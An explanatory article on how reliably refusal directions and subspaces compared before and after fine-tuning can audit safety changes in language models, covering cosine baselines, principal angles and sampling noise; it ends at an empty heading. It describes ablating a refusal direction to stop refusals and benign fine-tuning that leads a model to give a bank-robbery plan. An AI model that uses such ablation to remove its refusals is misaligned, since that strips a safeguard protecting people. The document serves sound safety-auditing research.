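# How reliable are subspace comparisons used to audit what fine-tuning changed?

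## What an auditor compares before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Developers use it to adapt a general chat model to medicine, coding or customer service, but it can also change behaviour they didn't mean to change. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, how to rob a bank, and it declined. After 200 training steps on 1,600 ordinary instruction-following examples, it answered with a plan. When it was trained for the same amount on school mathematics problems instead, it still declined.

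Auditors can detect such a change from the refusal rate, but they can't tell where in the model it occurred. They and interpretability researchers (people who study the inner workings of neural networks) therefore also extract a direction, or a space spanned by a few directions, associated with refusal or another safety-relevant behaviour. They do this before and after fine-tuning and measure how well the two results agree. Often they report a single number and conclude from it that the direction persisted or drifted. The reliability of that conclusion depends on how they obtained the two results, because both are estimates from a limited set of prompts.

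### Activations, layers and checkpoints

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the list has 4,096 entries, so we can treat it as an arrow in 4,096-dimensional space. Each layer takes this list as input and adds to it, and researchers call the running list the residual stream.

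A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are stored in matrices. Fine-tuning replaces a weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + ΔW. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an efficient and very common method, ΔW is the product of two thin matrices, which greatly reduces the number of trained values (Magakyan, Reisizadeh and colleagues, 2026, *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning*). Once the weights differ, the same prompt produces different activations. An auditor usually compares two checkpoints, or saved versions of the model: the base checkpoint and the fine-tuned checkpoint.

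### Extracting a direction

The refusal direction goes back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, who described it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model and recorded the activations at one layer and one token position. Then they averaged each class and subtracted:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

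This is the difference-in-means direction. The subtraction removes whatever the two classes have in common, such as the activation pattern of any English request, and leaves their average difference. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate r for every layer and for several token positions at the end of the prompt, then picked one using 32 further prompts per class. They tested it by ablation, which replaces every activation x with x − r̂(r̂ᵀx), where r̂ is r scaled to length one. This removes the component of x along r̂. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, ablating a single direction largely stopped the refusals, and adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

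Later work also computes a direction by subtraction, but the prompts, layer and token position vary. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) used 112 prompts per class and fixed the layer in advance, at layer 12 for Llama-3-8B and layer 16 for Mistral-7B. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) contrasted prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not refuse, rather than harmful prompts with harmless ones. This contrast is awkward for an audit because a fine-tuned checkpoint may refuse different prompts than the base model did, so the classes themselves can change. Cao and colleagues took the harmful-minus-harmless difference at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat template (the fixed text that hands the turn to the assistant). Following earlier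 work, they call the first a harmfulness direction and the second the refusal direction, and fine-tuning affected the two very differently. Because "refusal direction" can refer to several different objects, an auditor has to use the same contrast, layer and position for every model being compared.

Researchers mostly compare two directions u and v using cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite ways. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) it is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Cosine changes slowly at small angles, so a similarity of 0.94 may sound nearly identical but corresponds to an angle of about 20 degrees.

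### Extracting a subspace

Several directions may carry a behaviour together, in which case the auditor examines the subspace they span. A subspace is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the origin.

1. Put N activations into the rows of a matrix X and subtract the average row from each.
2. Form the covariance matrix Σ = XᵀX/(N − 1). For any unit vector v, the number vᵀΣv is the variance of the activations along v.
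3. Find the eigenvectors of Σ, the directions that Σ stretches without turning, so that Σv = λv. The factor λ is the eigenvalue, and here it equals the variance along v.
4. Keep the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. They span the subspace.

Principal component analysis finds the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ. Singular value decomposition finds them without forming Σ, by factoring the centred data matrix X into USVᵀ. The columns of V are the eigenvectors of Σ, and each eigenvalue is the square of the matching singular value in S, divided by N − 1. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies the same factorisation directly to the weight update ΔW.

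An auditor must choose k, the number of principal components to keep. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) analyzes differences between fine-tuned and baseline activations at up to 2,000 token positions, and sets k to the smallest number of components that together account for 90% of the variance, with a maximum of 50. This rule is sensible for describing one set of activation differences, but an auditor who applied it separately to two checkpoints could get subspaces of different dimensions, and the overlap expected by chance depends on dimension. Principal component analysis also ranks directions by variance, and the largest variance in a set of prompts may come from their topic or length and have little to do with refusal.

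### Principal angles

A single angle describes the relative orientation of two lines, but two k-dimensional subspaces need k angles, called the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen.

In practice, the angles between two subspaces can be computed without a search. Let the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ be orthonormal bases (unit vectors at right angles to each other) of the two subspaces. Any unit vector in the first subspace can be written as Q₁a, and any in the second as Q₂b, where a and b have length one. The cosine of the angle between them is aᵀ(Q₁ᵀQ₂)b. Its largest possible value is, by definition, the largest singular value of Q₁ᵀQ₂, and the remaining singular values are the cosines of the remaining angles. *Reasoning-Preserving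 Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) gives the derivation.

A constructed example with two planes in three dimensions makes this concrete. The first plane is the floor, with basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The second has the basis (1, 0.8, 0.6)/√2 and (1, −0.8, −0.6)/√2; both vectors have length one and their product is zero. Multiplying the bases gives

| Q₁ᵀQ₂ | second plane, vector 1 | second plane, vector 2 |
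| --- | --- | --- |
| floor, vector 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| floor, vector 2 | 0.566 | −0.566 |

If we call this matrix M, then MMᵀ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.64, so the singular values of M are 1 and 0.8, and the principal angles are 0 and 36.9 degrees. Both planes contain the line along (1, 0, 0), and the angle between them is 36.9 degrees.

Comparing the basis vectors one by one would have given cosines of 0.707 and −0.566 and missed the shared line. The choice of basis within a subspace is arbitrary, and the principal angles do not depend on it, so an auditor should compare subspaces by these angles rather than eigenvector by eigenvector. In this example, only the 36.9-degree angle is informative, because any two planes through the origin in three dimensions share at least a line, which guarantees an angle of zero.

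### Four claims that run together

"The refusal direction survived fine-tuning" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own measurement.

| Claim | Measurement |
| --- | --- |
| The direction kept its orientation | Cosine between the base and fine-tuned directions |
| It kept its length | Ratio of the two lengths, before any scaling to length one |
| The two classes are still separable | Gap between the classes along the direction, relative to their spread |
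| It still affects behaviour | Change in refusals after ablating or adding the direction |

The cosine between two vectors does not depend on their lengths. If every harmful prompt's activation moved halfway towards the harmless average, the difference in means would shrink by half, but its cosine with the original difference would still be 1. Separability depends on both the gap between the class means and the spread within each class. For example, if the gap fell from 2 to 1 and the standard deviation within each class fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the classes would still be four standard deviations apart.

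Cao and colleagues measured how well 138 fine-tuned models still separated harmful from harmless requests. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart in each base model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the template's last token, in the models whose refusals had weakened, the gap between the classes fell to a median of 0.53 of its original size while the spread grew by a factor of 1.30. The separation, which is the gap divided by the spread, fell to a median of 0.38 of its original value (dividing the two earlier figures gives about 0.41, but medians need not divide exactly). The classifier still ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 98% of the time. An auditor could therefore truthfully report either that the classes stayed separable or that more than half of the separation was gone.

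A direction's geometry can change little during fine-tuning even when the direction loses most of its causal effect. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on three tasks in turn, mixing in examples of refusals. The final refusal direction had a cosine of 0.827 with the base direction, kept 91% of its length (2.51 against 2.77), and still separated the prompts used to compute it. Ablating the refusal direction removed 69% of refusals in the base checkpoint, but ablating the fine-tuned checkpoint's own direction removed only 6%. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado conclude only that the model kept refusing through some mechanism that this direction, at this layer, did not capture.

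The result also depends on whether the auditor extracts a new direction from the fine-tuned model. *RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes an anchored analysis, which follows the fine-tuned activations relative to the base model's refusal geometry, from a comparative one, which re-estimates that geometry and compares the two versions. The two approaches can give quite different results. When Cao and colleagues refitted their classifier on each fine-tuned model, the median separation retained at the template's last token was 0.67, compared with 0.38 for the frozen classifier. Part of the loss measured with the frozen classifier was therefore a change in where the information lay. The comparative analysis has two sets of errors because it uses two estimates of the geometry.

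### Where the uncertainty comes from

The prompts are a sample, and a different sample would have given different averages. In *RAS* (2026), refusal directions from five prompt sets in one Llama model, with no fine-tuning in between, had a mean pairwise cosine of 0.939 and a standard deviation of 0.037. When a subspace has a small spectral gap (the difference between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one left out), a slight error in the covariance matrix can swap one direction for another. The choice of dataset and layer also changes what is being measured. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can shift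 the layer and token position at which the extraction finds the direction. Finally, results vary between training runs. Cao and colleagues saw harmful compliance differ by up to 26 percentage points between runs that differed only in the random seed. Using more prompts reduces the sampling error, including the part that a small gap magnifies, but not the variation due to the choice of dataset and layer or to the training run.

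Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared publicly released fine-tunes with their base models and concluded that "refusal-direction drift varies widely" within a model family. The cosine between the refusal directions of a fine-tune and its base model ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 for descendants of Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.71 to 0.98 for those of Qwen3-1.7B. They call the geometry a "per-checkpoint audit signal". One of the Qwen descendants, a guardrail model named DynaGuard, has a cosine of 0.92.

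Suppose an auditor estimates a model's refusal direction before and after fine-tuning and finds a cosine similarity of 0.92. To tell whether the direction moved, the auditor also needs to know how similar the two estimates would be if fine-tuning had changed nothing. If that baseline is 0.999, the direction has rotated by about 23 degrees, but if it is 0.93, there is almost nothing to explain. The figure from *RAS* shows that the lower baseline is plausible, although it comes from another model and from different prompt sets, and running the same prompts through both checkpoints cancels some of the error.

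Even the cosine of 0.18 is hard to interpret. In that checkpoint, Aegis, the gap between harmful and harmless activations had shrunk to about a tenth of the base model's, and the same sampling error changes the direction of a short vector much more than that of a long one. But the activations within each class had also moved closer together, which makes the averages more precise. The cosine alone doesn't show which effect is larger. It also depends on where the activations are measured. Han and Takahashi report that using a different layer, or pooling over several final tokens, can shift the cosine by about 0.5 for several checkpoints. They do not use it to decide whether a model is fit for release.

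## Choosing the similarity measure and its reference values

Two k-dimensional subspaces have k principal angles, θ₁ to θₖ in order of size, which researchers usually summarize as a single number. Four such summaries are common, and they can give very different impressions of the same change.

- The mean principal angle. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) uses it to compare the leading directions of two gradient matrices.
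- The largest principal angle, θₖ, which measures the worst mismatch.
- The average squared cosine, (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ)/k, which runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, apply it to refusal subspaces. When the two dimensions differ, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) divides by the smaller one, so a score of 1 means that the larger subspace contains the smaller.
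- The projector distance. The projector P = QQᵀ maps every vector to the nearest point of the subspace, and like the principal angles it does not depend on the choice of basis. The distance is the size of P₁ − P₂. In the operator norm (the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector) it equals sin θₖ. In the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) it combines all the angles.

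The Frobenius version contains the same information as the average squared cosine. Expanding the square gives ‖P₁ − P₂‖² = tr P₁ + tr P₂ − 2 tr(P₁P₂), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first two terms each equal k, and tr(P₁P₂) is the sum of the squared cosines, so the squared distance is 2k(1 − average squared cosine).

A constructed example shows what each summary leaves out. Suppose an auditor compares ten-dimensional subspaces from before and after fine-tuning. In one column, fine-tuning has left nine directions unchanged and replaced the tenth with one perpendicular to the whole original subspace. In the other two columns, the changes are spread evenly over all ten directions.

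| Summary | Nine unchanged, one replaced | All ten turn by 9° | All ten turn by 18.4° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean principal angle | 9° | 9° | 18.4° |
| Largest principal angle | 90° | 9° | 18.4° |
| Average squared cosine | 0.900 | 0.976 | 0.900 |
| Projector distance, operator norm (maximum 1) | 1.000 | 0.156 | 0.316 |
| Projector distance, Frobenius norm (maximum 4.47) | 1.414 | 0.700 | 1.414 |

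If fine-tuning replaces one of ten directions and leaves the other nine unchanged, the mean angle is only 9°, even though the replaced direction may be the one that carried refusal. The average squared cosine is 0.900, which a moderate turn of the whole subspace can also produce. The largest angle is 90°, but it would be the same if fine-tuning had replaced all ten directions. It is also often the noisiest angle, especially when the spectral gap is small. An auditor should list all ten angles, which fit on one line.

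### What unrelated directions would show

The chance reference is the similarity that unrelated directions or subspaces would show. In the simplest case, u is a fixed unit vector in d dimensions and v is a unit vector in a uniformly random direction. If we choose coordinates so that u lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is v₁, the first coordinate of v. Its distribution is symmetric about zero, so its mean is zero. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same expected value, so the expected value of v₁² is 1/d and the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√d.

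*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) applies this argument to 384-dimensional text embeddings and gets a standard deviation of 0.051 for the cosine, or about 2.9 degrees either side of a right angle. For a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, the standard deviation is 1/64, or 0.016, so a cosine of 0.05 is about three standard deviations from zero.

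The average squared cosine between a random subspace and a fixed k-dimensional one has expected value k/d in d dimensions. This is because the squared length of any unit vector in the random subspace is, on average, spread equally over d perpendicular directions, and the fixed subspace contains k of them. For planes at d = 4,096, the expected value is 2/4,096, or about 0.00049, and Sharma and colleagues measured 0.0005 for random planes in Llama-3-8B.

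For the other summaries, it is easier to simulate the reference values. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found a mean principal angle of about 88.7 degrees between random low-rank subspaces in roughly 4,000 dimensions. The mean is below 90 degrees because no principal angle can exceed 90. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages the cosines without squaring them and compares the result with 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces.

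### Why that reference is too easy to beat

These formulas assume that unrelated directions spread evenly over all d dimensions. Directions that researchers extract from a model do not, because they come from activations, and activations vary mostly along a few dimensions. The effective dimension measures how many:

effective dimension = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

Here tr Σ is the sum of the eigenvalues of the activation covariance matrix and tr(Σ²) is the sum of their squares. If r eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the result is r. Many papers call this quantity the participation ratio.

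A lemma in *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026), a quantum-computing paper, shows why the effective dimension should replace d. The dot product of two independent random vectors with covariance Σ has mean zero and variance tr(Σ²), and the squared length of each vector averages tr Σ. If the lengths don't vary much, the expected squared cosine is about tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)², which is one over the effective dimension. At an effective dimension of 50, the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√50 = 0.14, nine times its value for 4,096 equally active dimensions. For ten-dimensional subspaces, the expected average squared cosine is 0.2 with 50 equally active dimensions, compared with 0.0024 with 4,096.

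It takes surprisingly little to bring the effective dimension down that far. As a constructed example, give 4,095 directions a variance of 1 and the remaining one a variance of 671. That one direction holds only 14% of the total variance, but the effective dimension is 4,766² / (4,095 + 671²) = 50. (With a single dominant direction the lengths do vary, and the exact standard deviation is nearer 0.12 than 0.14.)

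Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured the effective dimension of activations in small transformers of width 768. It fell to roughly ten in the middle layers and rose to seventy or more at the last. In ten dimensions, the cosine similarity between random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.32, compared with 0.036 in 768 dimensions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) studied eighteen models of 7 to 120 billion parameters and found that the effective dimension of the residual-stream subspaces it examined did not rise with model width. If this holds for activations in general, increasing the width d lowers 1/√d but not the realistic reference value.

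*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured the difference between references directly. It took a difference-in-means direction for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, then generated 320 comparison directions in each of three ways.

| How the comparison directions arise | Standard deviation of their cosine with the real direction |
| --- | --- |
| Uniformly random in the whole space | 0.014 |
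| Random within the top eight principal components of the activations | 0.34 |
| Same prompt pairs, with the sign of each pair's difference flipped at random | 0.58 |

The middle figure, 0.34, also implies that about nine-tenths of the real direction's squared length lies in the top eight components. This is because the cosine between a random direction in an eight-dimensional subspace and a fixed unit vector has a standard deviation equal to the length of that vector's projection onto the subspace, divided by √8.

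The sign-flipped directions are too strict a standard for "unrelated" because they partly contain the real direction. Each pair's difference has a large component along the average difference, and flipping signs changes how those components add up without removing them. A quarter of the sign-flipped directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction, and Luo and colleagues show that using more pairs doesn't automatically reduce the spread.

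An auditor can get an intermediate reference value by simulation, as neuroscientists have done for years. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* tested whether two neural subspaces were perpendicular merely because neural activity has many dimensions, by drawing 10,000 random subspaces from the covariance of the recorded data. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* did the same with 1,000 random ten-dimensional bases. To draw a random k-dimensional subspace from a model's activations, the auditor can centre the activations and compute k weighted sums of them, using new normally distributed random weights for each sum. These sums span the subspace. Comparing many such subspaces gives the distribution of any summary in the table of angles. The result depends on which prompts supply the activations,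 so the auditor has to report the prompts.

Using too few prompts distorts this reference by making the estimated effective dimension too low. *Intention Collapse* (2026) points out that the effective dimension of N activations can't exceed N − 1, but the estimate is too low even when the true value is well below that limit. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) reports that 256 samples from 64 equally active dimensions give an estimate of about 51. For normally distributed activations, one over the estimate is about one over the true value plus 1/N (derived here from the expected value of tr(Σ²) in a sample). For the LeJEPA example, this gives 1/(1/64 + 1/256) = 51.2. An estimate of 36 from 128 prompts would correspond to a true value of about 50. Without the correction, the auditor would set the chance standard deviation at 0.17 instead of 0.14.

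### A published control with random vectors

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, compared extracted directions for refusal, a compliant persona and the default assistant character at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Absolute cosines between these directions ranged from 0.06 to 0.28, while cosines with a random unit vector were all below 0.045. Zhong and Li concluded that the directions share more structure than chance would give.

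Comparison with a uniformly random vector can't support that conclusion. Such a vector's cosine with any fixed direction has standard deviation 1/√d, however concentrated the activations are, so the control would have been just as small if all three directions had been arbitrary mixtures of a few dominant components. The refusal and persona directions have a cosine of −0.180 in Llama and −0.279 in Qwen. If the standard deviation is 1/√d, these are about 12 and 17 standard deviations from zero. If the effective dimension were 50, an illustrative value since Zhong and Li do not report one, they would be 1.3 and 2.0 standard deviations from zero.

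This objection doesn't undermine Zhong and Li's main claim, which is based on interventions. Steering Llama towards the compliant persona cut refusals from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 brought them back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. The random control is weak as well, since a uniformly random direction holds on average only 1/4,096 of the activation variance, so removing it changes almost nothing. A random direction drawn from the activation covariance would have been a harder test. Zhong and Li also needed to show that the persona direction isn't simply refusal reversed, and −0.180 is far enough from −1 to show that.

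### Persistence and relation need different references

The chance reference answers whether two directions have anything to do with each other. A claim that a direction persisted through fine-tuning is much stronger, and an auditor has to judge it against the no-change reference, the similarity two estimates would show if fine-tuning had moved nothing. (Repeated estimates within one checkpoint give a first idea of it.)

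Results from Sharma and colleagues show how far the overlap under resampling can be from the chance value. They fitted a plane for each of five categories of refusal, such as copyright and deception, then resampled the prompts and fitted the planes again. In Mistral-7B, the average squared cosine under resampling was 0.331, which is 707 times the chance value, and they describe the subspaces as highly reproducible. But 0.331 is equivalent to two angles of about 55 degrees, even though the model had not changed. Planes for different categories had an overlap of 0.332, although this figure is an average over the last twelve layers and the resampling figure is for only one of them. Llama-3-8B gave 0.686 for resampling and 0.667 between categories. Only Gemma-2-9B showed a clear difference, with 0.402 for resampling and 0.266 between categories.

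Suppose an auditor fine-tuned Mistral-7B and found an overlap of 0.33 between the old and new planes for one category. That overlap would be hundreds of times the level expected by chance, no lower than resampling alone produces, and no higher than the overlap with a different category's plane. The data would be compatible both with a plane that never moved and with one that fine-tuning had replaced with another category's plane.

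A low cosine can mislead in the same way. Han and Takahashi found a cosine of 0.18 for Aegis. Activations in Llama-3.2-1B have 2,048 entries, so under the simple formula this value is eight standard deviations from zero. If the effective dimension were 50, it would be only 1.3 standard deviations from zero, and the auditor could not say that any trace of the original direction remained.

### Randomised networks as a reference

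*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the question of reference values from geometric comparisons to whole analyses. Its title recalls a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had not corrected for testing thousands of locations. The paper ran a similar test on BERT, a language model, with random, untrained weights. It correlated the principal components of each layer's activations with whether each of 300 film reviews was positive. Some correlations passed the usual significance threshold, and a simple classifier trained on the activations also scored above chance.

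Correcting for the number of tests removes the spurious correlations. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network still passes along information about which words the review contains. The paper therefore proposes running the same analysis on B randomised copies of the network and computing

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Twenty randomised copies are enough to allow a p-value as low as 1/21, or 0.048. In a test with 100 copies and 1,000 reviews, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment clearly better than random guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the copies. According to the paper, the other layers also contain this information, since much of it is already in the word embeddings that enter the network.

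This matters for the first step of an audit, because harmful and harmless prompts contain different words. Subtracting their mean activations therefore yields a direction even in an untrained network, and that direction may separate the classes quite well. Randomisation is less useful for comparing checkpoints. One of the paper's proposals that needs less compute is to apply a random rotation to the activations. If an auditor did this to one checkpoint, its refusal direction would become uniformly random, and the reference value would again be 1/√d, which is easy to exceed. Randomising all the weights also removes the shared starting point that makes a base checkpoint and its fine-tuned version similar. A more demanding comparison would use a direction unrelated to safety, such as the mean activation on long prompts minus that on short ones, and measure its cosine between the same two checkpoints.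 If that cosine were just as high, the persistence would not be specific to refusal.

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can fail. The examples in the table apply them to refusal directions.

| Failure | Example in an audit | Effect of more prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimation error | Two samples of prompts give different directions | Shrinks only the sampling error |
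| Misspecification | One direction cannot describe several kinds of refusal | None |
| Non-identifiability | Several mechanisms explain the refusals equally well | None |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A high cosine serves as evidence that the model still refuses | None |

More prompts therefore fix only part of the first failure. The paper presents non-identifiability as the deepest of the four and illustrates it with a tiny system in which two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either is on. Either component alone accounts for the behaviour perfectly. Observing more inputs can't separate the two explanations, and neither can a preference for simplicity, because they are equally simple. An intervention can separate them. Forcing either component on while the input is off turns the output on, so both must be connected to it. The refusals that Ruellan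 and Benavides-Prado still saw after ablating the fine-tuned model's own direction may reflect a second route of this kind, but only further interventions could establish that.

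## How much sampling noise a difference-in-means direction carries

Using more prompts reduces the sampling error in a refusal direction. An auditor can calculate in advance by how much, from the number of prompts, the distance between the two class means and the spread within each class.

### The reliability formula

An auditor runs n harmful and n harmless prompts through one checkpoint whose activations have d dimensions. Let δ be the distance between the true class means, meaning those that unlimited prompts would give. Let σ be the standard deviation within each class, for now the same in every dimension. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, derives how closely two halves of such a sample agree. The same steps give the agreement between two full samples:

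1. Averaging n independent prompts divides the variance by n, so each class mean has variance σ²/n in every dimension.
2. Subtracting one mean from the other adds their variances. The estimated direction is therefore the true one plus noise, with variance 2σ²/n per dimension and 2dσ²/n in total.
3. The noise averages zero, so the expected squared length of the estimate is δ² + 2dσ²/n.
4. A second estimate from fresh prompts has its own independent noise. The expected dot product of the two estimates is δ², because every term that contains noise averages to zero.
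5. Dividing the expected dot product by the expected squared length gives the approximate cosine:

R = δ² / (δ² + 2dσ²/n) = 1/(1 + 2/κ), where κ = nρ²/d and ρ = δ/σ

R, the reliability of the direction, is the share of its expected squared length that is signal. The cosine between two estimates is about R. The cosine between one estimate and the true direction is higher, about √R, because only one of those two vectors is noisy. At R = 0.95, two estimates are about 18 degrees apart and each is about 13 degrees from the true direction.

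The last step treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages. Varshney checked this approximation (in the version for halves) by simulating eleven settings 300 times each, and the formula was never off by more than 0.0015. But the formula gives only the average cosine, and individual pairs scatter around that average. The cosines averaged 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.12 in a simulation with 64 dimensions, and 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.014 in one with 4,096 dimensions. Real activations have a low effective dimension, so an auditor should expect scatter closer to the 64-dimensional case when the reliability is low.

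### Estimating reliability from two halves

An auditor can also estimate R without knowing δ or σ, by splitting the prompts of each class into two halves and computing a direction from each. Every half has n/2 prompts per class, which doubles the noise variance, so the expected split-half cosine is

H = 1/(1 + 4/κ)

This is lower than R because each half contains less data. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists have used since 1910 to predict a full test's reliability from its halves, corrects for this. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies the formula to measurements of how irrelevant context changes a model's answers. In this notation, the formula is 2H/(1 + H). Dividing top and bottom by H gives 2/(1/H + 1) = 2/(2 + 4/κ) = 1/(1 + 2/κ), which is R. For example, a split-half cosine of 0.90 corresponds to a reliability of 0.947 for the full set.

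More generally, if one sample has reliability R, a sample k times as large has a predicted reliability of kR/(1 + (k − 1)R). For example, if a hypothetical pilot with 100 prompts per class gives an average split-half cosine of 0.60, the reliability of the full pilot is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. Reaching 0.95 would take k = 6.33, or about 633 prompts per class.

*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) shows that this formula can mispredict the gain from averaging when researchers compare whole representations and the noise lies in different directions from the signal. The expected cosine of a difference-in-means direction isn't affected, because the direction's squared length depends on the total amount of noise, not on where the noise points. This simplification may not hold for subspaces.

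*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) already uses the split-half cosine as a baseline. It measures the cosine between two directions, one for the penalty on false negatives and one for the penalty on false positives, and compares it with the agreement between halves of the patient sample as well as with 1.

### When the variance differs between dimensions

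The uneven variance of real activations doesn't change the formula for R much, because step 2 only adds up the variance over all dimensions. The total dσ² becomes tr Σ, the sum of the variances in the within-class covariance matrix. If the two classes have different covariance matrices Σ⁺ and Σ⁻, then

R = δ² / (δ² + (tr Σ⁺ + tr Σ⁻)/n)

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) uses almost the same quantities as R in its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the squared length of the estimated direction divided by tr Σ⁺ + tr Σ⁻. In synthetic data with a known true direction and 400 pairs of examples per run, the SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions. The formula for R implies a close relationship between the SNR and this cosine when n is fixed.

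If the SNR used the true δ, the reliability would be n·SNR/(1 + n·SNR). With the estimated length, however, the SNR is too high by 1/n on average. Two classes with identical means would have an SNR of about 1/n, and the formula would return a reliability of 0.5 for pure noise. Subtracting 1/n first gives R = 1 − 1/(n·SNR), which correctly returns zero in that case. (Both expressions are derived here and don't appear in the paper.)

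Varshney makes the equivalent correction to ρ by subtracting 2dσ²/n from the squared length of the estimate. In simulations with 2,048 dimensions and 256 samples per class, a true separation of 3.0 was estimated as 5.00 before the correction and 2.99 after it, and a true separation of 0.5 was estimated as 4.03 before and 0.44 after. The larger uncorrected estimate is only about 24% larger than the smaller one, although the true separations differ by a factor of six.

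The same bias affects any comparison of lengths. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank as the number of examples grew, while steering with the resulting vector improved. Step 3 leads us to expect this shrinkage, because a larger sample reduces the noise that lengthens the vector. At a reliability of 0.42, the estimated direction is about 1.5 times as long as the true one. To tell whether fine-tuning shortened a direction, an auditor should therefore correct both lengths before dividing them.

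### Varshney's measurements

Most published comparisons don't report the class separation. Varshney measured it in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model with 1,536-dimensional activations, using 256 harmful requests from AdvBench and 256 harmless, ordinary instructions from Alpaca. At six layers, ρ ranged from 33 to 61.

These values look large because ρ compares a distance built up over 1,536 dimensions with the spread in a single dimension. Dividing ρ by √d gives the separation per dimension, s = ρ/√d, and then κ = ns². This expression doesn't include the model's width, so s is better than ρ for comparing models.

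| Layer | Separation per dimension (s) | Split-half cosine, formula | Split-half cosine, measured | R for all 256 prompts per class (computed here) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.9800 | 0.9808 | 0.990 |
| 8 | 0.856 | 0.9791 | 0.9799 | 0.989 |
| 12 | 0.839 | 0.9783 | 0.9790 | 0.989 |
| 16 | 1.565 | 0.9937 | 0.9939 | 0.997 |
| 20 | 1.506 | 0.9932 | 0.9935 | 0.997 |
| 24 | 1.432 | 0.9924 | 0.9928 | 0.996 |

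The formula matched the measured split-half cosines to within 0.0008 at every layer. Those cosines ranged from 0.978 to 0.994 and measure the agreement between two halves of the data, each with 128 prompts per class. Varshney describes this range as the agreement between two independent runs, but two independent runs with 256 prompts per class would give cosines between 0.989 and 0.997.

The close match suggests that the prompts behaved roughly as independent draws, though the evidence comes from one model and one pair of datasets. As Varshney points out, the match doesn't show that the variance is the same in every dimension, because the estimate of dσ² is an estimate of tr Σ, the total variance across dimensions.

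Even the choice of prompts within those datasets mattered. Varshney first loaded some Alpaca instructions without the text they referred to, so the model was asked to summarize a missing passage. Fixing these prompts lowered ρ from 40.9 to 34.3 at one early layer and raised it from 54.9 to 59.0 at a later one. At the early layer, that cuts κ by about 30%. An auditor should measure the separation on the audit prompts instead of borrowing a value from another study.

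### The published cosine of 0.996

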